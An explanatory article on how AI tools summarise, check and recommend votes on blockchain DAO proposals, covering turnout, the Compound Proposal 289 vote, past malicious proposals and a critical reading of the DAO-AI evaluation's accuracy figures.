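# AI assistance in blockchain governance: proposal analysis, simulation, coordination and the risk of steering votes

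## How blockchain communities decide, and why few members take part

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that governs software or funds through votes tied to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share and no single party can rewrite. The best-known DAOs manage financial programs such as exchanges and lending markets. These programs are smart contracts, which are code on the blockchain that runs as written whenever someone calls it. Cong, Rabetti and colleagues (2025) report in *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* that more than 10,000 DAOs were active in early 2025, with $22.5 billion in their treasuries that March.

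Members vote on new code, on settings such as interest rates, and on spending. Most lack the time to study what they vote on, and AI systems have begun to help. These systems summarise and check proposals, recommend votes, simulate effects, help opposing groups reach agreement and sometimes cast votes themselves. How well they do this, and how much power their operators gain, depends a good deal on how the voting works.

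### Tokens and delegates

A governance token is a tradable token whose holders can vote, usually with one vote per token. Anyone can buy one, like a share in a listed company. In many DAOs, holding the token is not enough to vote. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) describes how holders at Compound (a lending protocol), Uniswap (an exchange for crypto tokens) and ENS (a naming service for blockchain addresses) must first delegate their tokens, either to their own address or to a delegate, which is a person, organisation or program that votes with them. The delegate cannot pass them on to anyone else. An address's voting power is the number of votes it can cast, from its own tokens and those that others have delegated to it.

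Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* that almost 30% of the votes cast at ENS on an average day came from addresses with no voting power, probably because their owners did not know that they had to delegate to themselves before voting.

### From forum draft to execution

Suppose a member of a lending DAO wants to change an interest rate. She starts by posting a draft on the community's forum, where others comment for a few days or weeks. Nobody has formal authority at this stage.

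The next step is a trial poll, usually on Snapshot, the most used platform for DAO votes recorded off the blockchain. Members sign their votes with their blockchain wallets and pay no fee. Uniswap's process has included two such polls, a "temperature check" and a "consensus check". These polls are customary, but *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Uniswap proposer can skip them and go straight to the binding vote, which counts regardless of any poll results.

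For the binding vote, she submits a written description and a payload, which contains the instructions the blockchain will execute if the proposal passes. Some DAOs restrict who can submit proposals. Pahari and colleagues examined 48 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain, chosen for their large treasuries. In 19 of them, only holders above a set amount of voting power can submit proposals, and in 13 only a named group can. Uniswap's threshold was 2.5 million votes until January 2024, when the community cut it to 1 million.

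Then the delegates vote, typically over several days with a public running tally. To pass, a proposal generally needs a majority and a quorum, the minimum voting power that must take part for the vote to count. If it passes, many DAOs impose a time lock, an enforced delay before execution, so that users who dislike the decision can take their money out first. Nine of the 24 DAOs with on-chain voting had no delay; in the rest it ran from one to three days. After that, anyone can trigger the payload, since the contract checks that the vote met the rules. Eleven of the on-chain DAOs also give a veto to a designated address, often a multisig, which is a wallet whose transactions need signatures from several people.

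The other 24 DAOs hold the deciding vote off-chain, on Snapshot. Voting is free, but the blockchain does not enforce the result, so a trusted group must carry it out, almost always through a multisig. The multisig's signatories can block a passed proposal by doing nothing. In a few DAOs, anyone can instead put down a cash deposit and assert the result, and token holders of a different protocol rule on any dispute.

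### Who votes

Published turnout figures range from a few per cent to over 60%, largely because researchers calculate turnout differently. It can be the share of token-holding addresses that vote, or the number of tokens voted as a share of all tokens in existence, those in circulation, or only those that holders have delegated.

Fritsch and colleagues found that, up to March 2022, the average vote at Compound and Uniswap drew less than 10% of the total token supply, or about 15% of the tokens then in circulation, so 7.5% of circulating tokens would have been enough to win. Cong and colleagues found turnout of 6.3% of circulating tokens over 2,988 Snapshot proposals in 216 DAOs from 2020 to 2024. They included only the quarter of each DAO's proposals that drew the most votes, so turnout on ordinary proposals was presumably lower. By their account, shareholders vote 70% to 80% of shares at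 American public companies.

*Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports a much higher average participation of 64% for a family of DAOs on the Internet Computer blockchain. This is a percentage of the voting power of "neurons", which are deposits of tokens that holders have locked up in order to vote. It excludes all other tokens, so it indicates little about participation among token holders as a whole.

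In *QOC DAO*, Jansen and Verdot (2025) cite turnout of 20% to 30% of token holders on critical votes, a figure they take from another work. That is hard to reconcile with the direct counts by Feichtinger and colleagues, who found that the share of holders voting was particularly low at all four DAOs for which they plotted it. At ENS, however, about 60% of holders were represented in the average vote when people whose delegates voted for them are included. ENS had required everyone to name a delegate before claiming their free tokens.

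The concentration of voting power is easier to establish. Feichtinger and colleagues found that in 17 of 21 DAOs, fewer than ten addresses controlled more than half of all delegated votes. At Compound, it took six. Cong and colleagues found that on the average proposal, the top tenth of voters held 76.2% of the votes cast and the largest voter held 37.5%. For Uniswap, *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) puts the largest voter's average share at 46% of votes cast, over 48 polls and binding votes. These figures treat each address as a separate voter, but one person can own several, so true concentration may be higher. The evidence on how concentration changes over time is mixed. The Uniswap figures show a slow decline, while Cong and colleagues found concentration rising over a DAO's first 30 proposals.

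Few members vote because an informed vote takes hours of unpaid reading about unfamiliar code and finance, and a small holder's vote will almost never decide anything. On-chain votes also cost a transaction fee, which is the greatest burden for small holders. At Uniswap, more people vote in the free polls, but more tokens are cast in the binding round because that is when the large holders vote.

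*Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (2026), using quarterly data, found that participation rises with the number of proposals up to a breakpoint, then responds much less to further increases. This suggests that as the workload grows, control drifts towards the few members who can keep up.

Delegation helps only partly. At Compound and Uniswap, delegates backed by many holders, with no single holder supplying most of their votes, had only about 10% of the voting power or less. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) argues that delegation in its current form often worsens inequality and leaves holders with delegates who do not share their interests.

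### Compound's Proposal 289

A July 2024 vote at Compound showed how low attention can harm a DAO. A group called the Golden Boys, led by a large holder known only as Humpy, wanted the DAO to put some of its own token, COMP, into an investment vault that the group had built. In its third attempt, Proposal 289, the group asked for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, for one year. According to *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), on the on-chain voting website Tally, the proposal's payload would transfer the tokens and permit the Golden Boys' multisig to invest them.

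The description gave the sum, 499,000 COMP, as 5% of the treasury's idle COMP. That seems inconsistent with the group's first request, in May, which described 92,000 COMP in the same words, as Tally shows. If 92,000 was 5%, then 499,000 was about 27%. Bankless' *Compound Reels as Whale Voter Dominates DAO* put it at a quarter of the treasury. The sum is about 5% of all 10 million COMP in existence, which may explain the mistake. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) repeated the 5% figure.

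Wintermute, one of the delegates, raised the more serious objection that the DAO could not recall the money on its own, because even after voting to permit a withdrawal it had to trust the Golden Boys' signatories to make it. Humpy replied that the contract allowed only a fixed set of actions and that talk of stealing was misleading.

Voting opened late on Thursday 25 July and closed on Sunday 28 July. Using blockchain data, Pahari and colleagues found that 563,591 of the 682,191 votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes. Until then the proposal had only about 118,600, far short of the 400,000 that Compound required as a quorum and almost exactly what the second attempt had when it failed earlier that month. Anyone who checked the tally on Sunday morning would have seen it heading for the same defeat. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, with 51.8% in favour.

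The votes came from 29 addresses that had collected more than 560,000 COMP through four exchanges over the previous four months and borrowed another 118,089 from Compound. Forum members had suspected a holding of about 325,000 COMP.

Tally lists 578,660 votes against the second attempt, and the third and last drew 55,000 more. Pahari and colleagues, who blame apathy among other things, write instead that fewer votes went against each successive attempt. The regular opponents did vote, but they had no time to find more support once the late votes came in.

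Proposal 289 also illustrates the denominator problem. The votes on both sides add up to 13% of the total supply of COMP, which is above average for Compound. But only 57 addresses took part, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*, and Feichtinger and colleagues had counted 208,049 addresses holding COMP eighteen months earlier. Measured by addresses, turnout was about 0.03%.

Delegates quickly drafted defensive proposals, and within days the Golden Boys agreed to cancel theirs before any money moved. In exchange, the protocol introduced fee sharing for COMP holders, according to *Strengthening DeFi*, an account by OpenZeppelin, the security firm that advises Compound. OpenZeppelin counts this as a prevented attack, but one could equally call it a settlement, since the side that won the vote got something for giving up the money.

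Compound then created a guardian with power to cancel proposals. The first term expired on 17 February 2025, and Tally's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025) shows that no one proposed a renewal until 26 March, which left the post empty for more than five weeks. The current term runs to February 2030. A simpler safeguard was already available in the standard voting contracts that OpenZeppelin publishes. They include an optional module that keeps voting open for a minimum period after a proposal reaches its quorum, which in this case would have given opponents time to respond.

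### What a language model does with a proposal

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It splits a proposal into words or parts of words, which engineers call "tokens" (unrelated to governance tokens). The model receives the proposal, the user's question and instructions from the operator, whoever runs the system, as one sequence. From that sequence it computes a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A summary made this way is new text, not a set of extracts. It can be clear and well judged and still contain wrong figures that look the same as correct ones.

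The model can draw on patterns from its training, which ends at some date, and on the text in its input. It has no access to the blockchain, the forum or the treasury's balance unless the operator connects it to tools that fetch them. For example, a model given only the description of Proposal 289 would have had little to check the 5% figure against. If the operator had also supplied the May proposal, the model could have done the division. The operator's choice of sources therefore partly determines the answer.

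An AI assistant informs or advises voters but does not vote, while a voting agent casts votes for a token holder. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) mentions both as remedies for low turnout. Software could alert members to proposals that deserve their attention, or vote on their behalf according to preferences set in advance. Jansen and Verdot treat the two as stages. In their plan, people first rate each option against agreed criteria, then AI agents supply ratings while people keep the final decision, and finally the agents decide alone.

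### Formal authority and influence

Formal authority is the power to propose, vote, veto or execute under the rules. Anyone can identify it by reading a DAO's contracts, and the Golden Boys used only this kind of power in the vote. Influence is the ability to change how others use their formal authority. For example, Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin did not need votes to warn Compound's delegates about the group's purchases. Proposers have both, because they have the right to propose and also choose the wording and order of the options. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, found that options a proposal's author voted for drew far more support than others, even from other voters.

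An AI assistant has no formal authority, but with so few votes cast, it may not need any to change an outcome. The margin on Proposal 289 was 48,555 votes, about half a per cent of all COMP. An adviser would have reversed the result by persuading non-voters with slightly more COMP than that to vote for the losing side.

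## Reading and checking a proposal

Voters read a proposal's description, but the blockchain executes its code, called the payload. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, points out that nothing guarantees the two match. A mismatch can be a mistake or a fraud. A proper review therefore has to cover the description, the code and any community discussion of them. Language models can help with most of this work, though ordinary software does a surprising amount of it better.

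### Collecting the material and decoding the payload

A reviewer first needs the description, the forum thread and the payload. Ordinary software can fetch these, because each new on-chain proposal is recorded in the governance contract's event log, which a simple program can monitor continuously. A tool that only follows the forum can miss a proposal, since an attacker need not announce it there. In October 2023, an attacker hid a malicious proposal in a flood of others at Synthetify, a protocol on the Solana blockchain whose DAO had been inactive since the previous December. Ma, Jiang and colleagues, in *Understanding Security Issues in the DAO Governance Process*, report that no member took part during the seven-day voting period and that the DAO lost $230,000. Even a DAO with a veto needs someone to flag malicious proposals. Pahari and colleagues mention Yuan Finance, where a vetoer could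 have cancelled a malicious proposal but did not.

A language model's summary looks just as complete when a crucial spreadsheet or a late objection is missing, so gaps at this stage are hard to spot later.

The payload then needs decoding, because it arrives as a long string of digits and letters. Software splits each call into the address of the target contract, any sum of cryptocurrency to send, a four-byte code that identifies the function, and the function's parameters. It looks up the function's name in the interface the contract's developers published. If they published nothing, it can try a public database of codes and names, but the result is less certain because there are only about 4.3 billion possible codes and two functions can share one. Without published source code, a reviewer may learn a function's name but not what it does, and Ma and colleagues found none for 5,571 of the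 roughly 65,000 target addresses they examined.

Calls can also sit inside other calls. *AgentDAO* (Ao, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives the payload for a simple change at Compound, which sets a new cap of 5,000 on deposits of one asset. The cap applies to Compound's market on Arbitrum, a cheaper network that runs on top of Ethereum. The outermost call, "createRetryableTicket", only sends a message to Arbitrum, so a reviewer who reads no further won't learn about the cap. Inside it are two more calls, "updateAssetSupplyCap" and "deployAndUpgradeTo".

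A language model is useful once the raw string has been decoded. For example, it can explain why changing one number requires a call with "upgrade" in its name. If it has to decode the string itself, it may produce a plausible but wrong function name or misplace a decimal point. Token contracts usually count in tiny units, so a transfer of 499,000 COMP appears as 499,000 followed by eighteen zeros.

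### Comparing the description with the code

Ma and colleagues collected data up to September 2024 on 3,348 DAOs across nine blockchains, leaving out any with fewer than four proposals or eight recorded votes. They could compare text with code for 35,518 of the 65,436 proposals. Most of the rest came from XDAO, a platform that does not support descriptions.

Their program first picked out the sentences that describe code, using BERT, a small language model that they had trained further on 2,000 hand-labelled sentences. A grammar parser then extracted the action, its object and its details from each sentence, for example "transfer", "ARENA tokens" and an amount. The program also decoded the payload into named calls. It converted both sets of phrases into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and counted a function as mentioned if the cosine of the angle between the two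 vectors was above 0.75. For parameters, it searched the text for the number, name or address itself.

By this test, 32,500 proposals, or 91.5%, were inconsistent, mostly because text was missing. The program found no description of the code in 22,042 cases, and a description but no code in 2,384. Another 8,268 left out a function or a parameter. (These categories add up to 194 more than the total, apparently because of a counting error in the smallest group of DAOs.) None of the proposals expressly ruled out something that the code did.

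The program also made mistakes, which Ma and colleagues measured by checking 1,500 functions by hand. Of the functions it reported as missing from the description, 81% were actually missing, and it found 87% of all the missing ones. The results for parameters were similar. Some false alarms arose because a description linked to a web page instead of stating a detail.

Ma and colleagues also tried their methods on 13 malicious proposals from past attacks and flagged all of them, 12 for their text and one for another reason. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that flagged 91.5% of proposals at random would catch all 12 about a third of the time. Eight of the 13 attacks (62%) had no usable description, the same share as among proposals in general, so a missing description is almost no help in identifying an attack. Voters who get a warning on nine proposals out of ten will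 also soon ignore it.

The same study also found that in 176 of the DAOs, an address other than the governance contract's controlled some of its privileged functions. In one of them, "mini dao", an address chosen by the developer could change the length of votes and the threshold for proposals. Such an address may belong to a legitimate guardian or serve as a back door, and members usually have no documentation to tell them which. In one further DAO, the developer could replace the governance contract's code.

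To assess the documentation, Ma and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, a chain of yes-or-no questions. Only 71 DAOs explained their governance process to members. When the researchers checked 100 documents by hand, they found that the model had missed about a third of those that explained how to join or how the process works, and had got nothing right on the rule about how members leave. DAOs with documentation averaged 3,342 voters, compared with 33 for those without it. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that documentation encourages participation. But the difference may reflect size, because large, popular DAOs also have the money to write documentation. All 11 DAOs in the study that held more than $20 million maintained a website.

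### Writing a payload from a description

AgentDAO works in the opposite direction, turning a user's plain-language description of what a proposal should do into a payload. Ao and colleagues built it around GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and DAOLang, a small programming language they designed. The model first works out what the user wants and which assets, networks and numbers are involved. It then retrieves similar examples and writes a short DAOLang program, which ordinary software translates into a payload. The system checks the program for errors and runs the payload on a simulated blockchain. If something goes wrong, the model gets the error message and tries again.

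Ao and colleagues tested it on 155 proposals that Compound had executed in 2023 and 2024. The payload was identical to the real one in 102 cases and different but with the same effect in 37, a success rate of 89.68%. The other 16 failed, mainly because the request was ambiguous or required something DAOLang could not express. Some of the successful payloads would have cost far more in transaction fees than the originals.

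When Ao and colleagues removed the layer that retrieves examples and writes DAOLang, the success rate fell to 12.26%. The model interpreted requests well enough but could not reliably produce the exact code by itself.

A reviewer could check a proposal by having such a system generate a payload from the description, then comparing its effects with those of the real payload. The system fails on about 10% of proposals from a single, well-documented protocol, so it would raise many false alarms, but it would still be far more selective than a test that flags nine proposals in ten.

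### Money, permissions and parameters

A warning is more useful when it reflects what is at stake, so the reviewer lists every transfer of money, every change in who controls something, and every setting that changes, with its old and new values. Ordinary software can read the current values from the blockchain and do the arithmetic. A language model can explain what a setting means and who is likely to gain or lose from the change.

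Judging which items matter most is harder, and a list sorted by dollar value can put the most dangerous one last. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which examines 69 malicious proposals, describes such a case at Fei DAO. The proposal's text described a routine asset swap, but the payload instead contained a call named "changeProxyAdmin". A proxy is a contract with a fixed address that passes calls to code stored elsewhere, and its admin can replace that code. The call would have given an attacker control of the DAO without itself moving any money.

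The same work describes a proposal at Pepe Cash DAO that cited an earlier discussion, named wallets and gave precise amounts, but whose actual recipient was fabricated. To catch this, software would have to compare the recipient's address with a list of wallets that the DAO already trusts. Matching function names would help little, because honest and dishonest transfers use the same function. Both cases are among nine previously unreported ones that the projects confirmed when the researchers contacted them.

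### Similar past proposals

Earlier proposals can help a reader judge whether a sum or a setting is normal. Language models are good at finding them because they can match texts that say similar things in different words. AgentDAO's results indicate that the choice of matches makes a difference. It succeeded about 7% of the time with no past examples to imitate, and did best with up to four. When it selected examples by general similarity alone, without labels for the functions and assets involved, its best result was 79.35%.

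Attackers also imitate earlier proposals. The Fei DAO proposal copied the form of an earlier trade with the same partner, which voters had approved. In July 2022, an attacker at YAM, another DAO, reused the description of an old proposal for returning rewards to the DAO, but the new proposal's code transferred ownership of the governance contract. Ma and colleagues say in one place that this cost $3.1 million, but their table of attacks lists it as blocked. In both cases, an assistant that retrieved the earlier proposal and reported a close match would have made the fraud more convincing. The assistant also needs to retrieve the old payload and have ordinary software compare it with the new one line by line.

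### The Tornado Cash proposal

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily tell who withdrew what. On 20 May 2023, holders of its TORN token approved a proposal that the writer Molly White described as ostensibly about penalising cheats in the network. The proposal was supposed to work the same way as an upgrade they had passed before, and *SoK* attributes its approval to this resemblance. The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reports that a security researcher known as Samczsun found that the attacker had added an extra function.

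The function let the attacker delete the contract that held the proposal's code. The attacker had created this contract in a way that allowed new code to be placed later at the same address, and replaced the code after the vote but before execution. The new version gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, enough for full control. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* notes that, technically, token holders had not voted for the code that ran.

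Estimates of the damage range from $1.1 million (White) to $2 million (Ma and colleagues). According to ForkLog, a crypto news site, the attacker moved 483,000 TORN out of the governance contract and sold 379,300 of them for about $680,000. The attacker then proposed to undo the takeover, and the holders regained control after a vote with 517,000 TORN in favour and none against.

Most of the checks described so far would have let this proposal through. Its payload pointed to a contract that held a harmless version of the code during the vote. A search for precedents would have found the earlier upgrade and made the new one look safer. Running the payload on a copy of the blockchain while voting was open would have shown the harmless version.

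Comparing the code line by line with the earlier proposal would have exposed the extra function. The other check that would have worked is tracing how the attacker had created the contract, which would have shown that its code could change. Ma and colleagues' method catches the case this way, rather than by finding a mismatch between text and code. It also causes very few false alarms. Among the roughly 65,000 target addresses in their main data, they found 110 created in a way that can allow their code to be replaced, but none that could delete itself.

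Ordinary software can do both checks. A language model could have explained why a proposal about penalties doesn't need to delete itself, but only if the operator had given it the code.

### Writing the summary

The reviewer now has the proposal text, its discussion thread, a list of effects and some precedents, but voters want a half-page summary. Language models are most useful for this step because ordinary programs cannot condense a long argument into readable prose. Invented facts are also hardest to notice in such a summary.

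*Intelligent Decentralized Governance* (2025) gives some idea of how often language models make errors when analyzing proposals. The study used 65 past proposals from KlimaDAO, which deals in carbon credits. A language model received each proposal with charts of the DAO's finances, then wrote an explanation and a recommendation for a particular kind of token holder. When the model was asked for an answer directly, 60% of its outputs contained a wrong figure, a misused term or an inconsistency. When it was asked to reason through the proposal in steps, the rate fell to 32.31% (21 of 65 outputs).

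The study calls this rate acceptable and says that most of the remaining errors were small, such as 11.5 million instead of 11.25 million. But voters use summaries to avoid reading the original, so they are unlikely to catch the errors themselves. Software could catch many of them by checking each figure against the source documents.

Two annotators also scored the explanations for clarity, and 69.2% scored well with tailored instructions, compared with 52.3% with general ones. The scoring gave credit for qualities such as orderly reasoning, a comparison of the options and a firm recommendation, but not for accuracy, so a wrong explanation could get full marks. The researchers did not compare the outputs with summaries written by people. They project a 40% rise in participation, but this assumes that 60% of lapsed voters would vote after seeing a clear explanation, and no actual voters took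 part in the study. The study's best-known figure, a 97% match with past results, concerns the recommended votes, not the quality of the summaries.

If members get only the advice tailored to people like them, they no longer have a common account of the proposal to debate. For one proposal, KIP-42, the system advised long-term holders to vote for option A, which would reduce the yield paid to holders, and short-term traders to prefer option B, which would keep it higher. The long-term holders read that the treasury's reserves had shrunk by 18% in a quarter. The traders read that option B could empty the treasury within six months, but that they could still extract value in the meantime. Both groups would benefit from all of these facts.

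A summary can also leave out dissent. Suppose that forty people welcome a proposal on the forum and one delegate points out, as Wintermute did with Proposal 289, that the DAO could not get its money back. A summary that reflects the balance of opinion will describe the response as positive, and a sentiment score will record one negative post out of 41. The objection matters because of its content, which counting posts cannot measure. It is better to have the model list every distinct objection, however few people hold it, with a link to the post. Software can confirm that the link works and that the quoted words appear in the post, but a person still has to judge whether the summary represents the objection fairly.

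### Tools offered to voters

Optimism, another network that runs on top of Ethereum, paid for assistants of this kind. *AI Assistant for governance support Mission Request*, from a team of delegates called SEED Latam, offered a baseline grant of 8,000 OP, the network's token, for up to two teams. The request received 52.85% support in a vote that ended in February 2024, according to Optimism (2024). Several other requests on the same ballot received much more support, including one on governance participation with 79.79%.

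One grant went to the software team bleu, which built a chatbot, GovGPT, and a forum summary tool, GovSummaries. *[grant update] bleu Governance Assistant AI* explains that GovGPT retrieves passages from governance documents and forum posts and gives them to an OpenAI model with the user's question. To test it, the team had language models generate questions and answers from the same documents, then asked the community to correct them. One volunteer reported reviewing 81 of the 231.

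GovSummaries sorts each forum post into a category, such as "discussion", "feedback" or "unimportant", and uses different instructions for each category. Dissent could easily be lost at this step, because an objection labelled "unimportant" may never get a proper summary.

The team wrote that the first chatbot "fell short of expectations" and that the work had gone over budget. Questions about time were a particular problem because the model confused old information with current information. That is a serious fault in governance, where an old rule can look just as authoritative as the one that replaced it. In later updates, the team reported consistent and accurate answers in internal tests but gave no error rate. After the final update, a user reported that he kept getting the same error message. The team replied after a delay that it had fixed the bug. It is unclear whether GovGPT is still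 running.

The same is true of the product from x23.ai, the second grantee. In *S5 grantee*, x23.ai announced public betas of a chatbot and a news feed summarising forum activity and proposed changes to Optimism's software.

The best-known plan at Arbitrum never got past discussion on the forum. ORA, a company that builds AI tools for blockchains, posted there to ask what it should add to Tally's voting website. It suggested a summary tab for each proposal, a weekly digest, a summary of forum opinion, and "domain experts", small models that would each follow one area of the DAO's work and comment on related proposals. Arbitrum's forum index shows that the post had 15 replies and 1,847 views by late July 2025. Tally has since announced that it is closing down, so any tools built into its website will have to move elsewhere, though the site was to stay online for a while to give large clients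 time to switch.

Another proposed product got less attention. *[Looking Beta Testers] Introducing Curia AI* invited Arbitrum's members to try an assistant that combines forum posts, votes and delegates' records. The forum index shows 57 views and no replies. Delegates care about where summaries appear, though they do not seem to object to summaries themselves. *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, a separate Arbitrum project, reports that all the delegates in its working group wanted AI comments on the forum handled with care, and that nobody wanted to read "AI slop" or have summaries posted at random in a live debate.

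Polkadot is a network that connects several blockchains. In *Use of AI Within Polkadot*, Barakion suggested short AI summaries of proposals, with pros and cons, because most users have neither the time nor the expertise to judge every proposal. He also wanted any user to be able to run an AI check on a proposal's code. One respondent warned against letting AI decide in place of the community. Barakion answered that he wanted the opposite, because people who cannot follow a proposal now depend on a small circle of experts, and summaries would let them check what those experts say.

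Another member had tried using AI to explain Polkadot's technology and write code for it, and found the results worse than for ordinary web software. He thought someone would have to build a model specifically for Polkadot, and Barakion agreed. Members discussed ideas for tools in the thread but did not launch one. Giving a general model the relevant documents with each question, as GovGPT does, would address part of the problem and cost less than building a specialized model.

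## Recommending a vote

An assistant that recommends a vote, rather than just summarizing the proposal, has to weigh the proposal's effects against some goal, and its operator has to choose that goal. Researchers usually judge the recommendations by how often they match the outcomes of past votes. This is easy to measure, but most DAO proposals pass, so an assistant that recommended approving everything would score well.

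*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs and found that it agreed with the results 92.5% of the time. These figures support a weaker conclusion than the one in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains. The survey calls the test the most systematic evaluation to date and takes it as a sign that language models can already approximate the typical voter.

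### How DAO-AI reaches a recommendation

DAO-AI takes a link to a Snapshot proposal and returns one of the listed options with a written justification. Four tools collect the information it uses. One fetches the proposal and its votes. Another reads the forum thread and scores the comments for tone and support. A third measures how the vote developed, including which option led in each quarter of the voting period and whether large blocks of votes arrived suddenly. The last looks up the price of the DAO's token and the value of users' deposits in the three days before and after a vote.

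All this goes to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which is instructed to choose the option that will maximise the organisation's long-term growth. It must also assume that its advice could change the outcome, treat the running tally as only one piece of evidence, and count a fall in price or deposits after a similar past proposal as a failure.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes an AI delegate, which should vote as the people it represents would, from an AI trustee, which should act in their interests even when they would choose differently. Capponi and colleagues instruct DAO-AI as a trustee but grade it as a delegate, because its score rises only when it matches the voters. If the voters make a mistake and DAO-AI advises against it, the scoring counts that as an error. Compound was not one of the eight DAOs, but the same scoring would have rewarded an assistant for advising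 Compound's members to hand $24 million to the Golden Boys through Proposal 289.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of proposals on which the recommendation and the final result are the same. Capponi and colleagues also calculate two others for each proposal and then average them over all proposals:

- Token agreement = voting power cast for the option DAO-AI recommended ÷ all voting power cast
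- Headcount agreement = number of voters who chose that option ÷ number of all voters

Suppose that 90 members with one token each vote yes, and ten members with 50 tokens each vote no. "No" wins by 500 tokens to 90. A recommendation to vote no matches the result and 85% of the tokens cast, but only 10% of the voters. DAO-AI averaged 91% agreement on both the token and headcount measures.

Among people who had voted at least five times, the average voter chose the winning option 76.6% of the time. Capponi and colleagues compare this with the 92.5% match and conclude that DAO-AI mirrors collective decisions more reliably than the average participant.

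But the 92.5% is an average over proposals, while the 76.6% is an average over voters, so proposals with many voters affect the second figure more. If nine proposals each have ten voters who all agree, and 1,000 other people split 60 to 40 on a tenth, an assistant that gets only the first nine right scores 90%. The average voter scores 63%, because most people voted only on the disputed proposal. The real data are similarly lopsided. A quarter of the proposals drew ten voters or fewer, but the mean was 1,143.

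The gap between DAO-AI and human voters is much smaller in closer comparisons. Capponi and colleagues also give voters' agreement rates for four kinds of proposal, which average 88.1% when weighted by the number of proposals of each kind. When they weight votes by tokens, the average agreement rates are 91.2% for DAO-AI and 90.8% for people.

The paper's formula for success sets a different test, which DAO-AI passes if its average exceeds the median voter's score. The paper reports a human median of 96%. If this is the median used in the formula, DAO-AI fails the test.

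### Easy votes and contested ones

The breakdown by kind of proposal shows where the matches came from:

| Kind of proposal | Number | DAO-AI's agreement with the result | Voters' agreement with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no, calls for a change | 2,553 | 99.1% | 94.3% |
| Yes-or-no, no change | 398 | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 89.1% | 83.3% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 35.7% | 42.1% |

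Proposals to change the protocol made up 86% of the total and about 91% of DAO-AI's matches. On the other 469 proposals, DAO-AI matched the result about 59% of the time and voters about 58%.

Capponi and colleagues do not report how well always voting to approve would have done. Other research suggests this would be hard to beat. Balietti and colleagues found that approving options take about 80% of voting power on Snapshot, and they cite work on three early DAO platforms where 75% to 90% of proposals passed. At Compound, an average of 88.6% of the votes on a proposal were in favour.

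The labels in the breakdown are ambiguous. According to the note under the table, "change" describes a proposal's content, but the caption of a related table refers to the direction of the decision. If the label records what the DAO decided, always choosing change would have scored 86%, which is lower than DAO-AI's score. If it records what the proposal asked for, the table does not show how many proposals passed, so always choosing change could have scored higher or lower than 86%. The votes are public, so anyone with the list of proposals could check which meaning is right.

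The sample also contains many routine proposals. Balancer, an exchange, and Aura, which pays rewards to people who supply exchanges with funds, account for just over half of the sample. The largest category, at 23%, is changes to liquidity settings and supported assets.

Voters need advice most when a decision is close. Capponi and colleagues separately analysed the 156 contested votes, fewer than one in twenty, in which the winner had 60% of the voting power or less. DAO-AI matched the result in 54.2% of them, scoring 58.1% on yes-or-no proposals and 42.1% on those with more options. With so few votes, the overall figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the yes-or-no result in particular could be little better than chance. Capponi and colleagues write that DAO-AI keeps its advantage over typical voters in contested votes, but they give no human score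 for them.

They also note that on these votes, 67% of voters but only 45% of voting power backed the recommended option. They take this to mean that DAO-AI sides with ordinary members more than with large holders. However, the same table puts the winning option's average share of voting power at 37%, and the recommended option can't average more than the winner if the option with the most voting power wins. Another table gives the winner's average share across all proposals as 94% for one run of DAO-AI and 97% for another, although the advice doesn't affect that share. Until someone explains these figures, the claim about ordinary members is doubtful.

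### Whether the model could have known the results

In the main run, DAO-AI had data from the end of the voting period, including which option was ahead. Voters cannot use advice that arrives so late, and a model that sees the tally could simply choose the leading option instead of judging the proposal. Capponi and colleagues therefore also tested the system using only information available when voting opened, such as the text, the proposer's reputation and similar past proposals. Agreement was 91.7%, less than one percentage point below the main run. The later data changed DAO-AI's choice on 134 proposals, for a net gain of about 26 matches.

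gpt-4o-mini may also have memorized some of the results, since DAO votes and forum threads are public and the model was trained on a large amount of public text. The early run does not rule this out, because a model can reproduce a memorized result without being shown the tally. Capponi and colleagues report no test for memorization, such as comparing DAO-AI's performance on votes held before and after the model's training cutoff.

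DAO-AI's results on contested votes are some evidence against both explanations. A model that copied the leading option or remembered the winner should also do well when the result is close, and DAO-AI did not. More likely, it recognised ordinary proposals and recommended approving them, as DAOs usually do. It could still predict routine votes fairly well, but this would be of little use to members, who can already expect routine proposals to pass.

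### Prices after the vote

Capponi and colleagues also checked whether token prices and users' deposits rose after decisions that DAO-AI had endorsed. Depending on the kind of proposal, prices rose after 46% to 52% of these decisions, and deposits rose after 40% to 55%. The price range excludes the smallest category, in which prices rose after only 32% of endorsed decisions. For the options that the DAOs adopted, the figures were 46% to 48% for price and 40% to 54% for deposits. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the system's logic is "economically valid rather than random or purely mimetic".

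These numbers cannot show good judgement, because DAO-AI and the DAOs made the same choice on more than 90% of proposals. They agreed on 99.1% of yes-or-no proposals for a change, so the price figures, 45.9% and 45.7%, cover almost the same events. Always approving would have produced similar figures.

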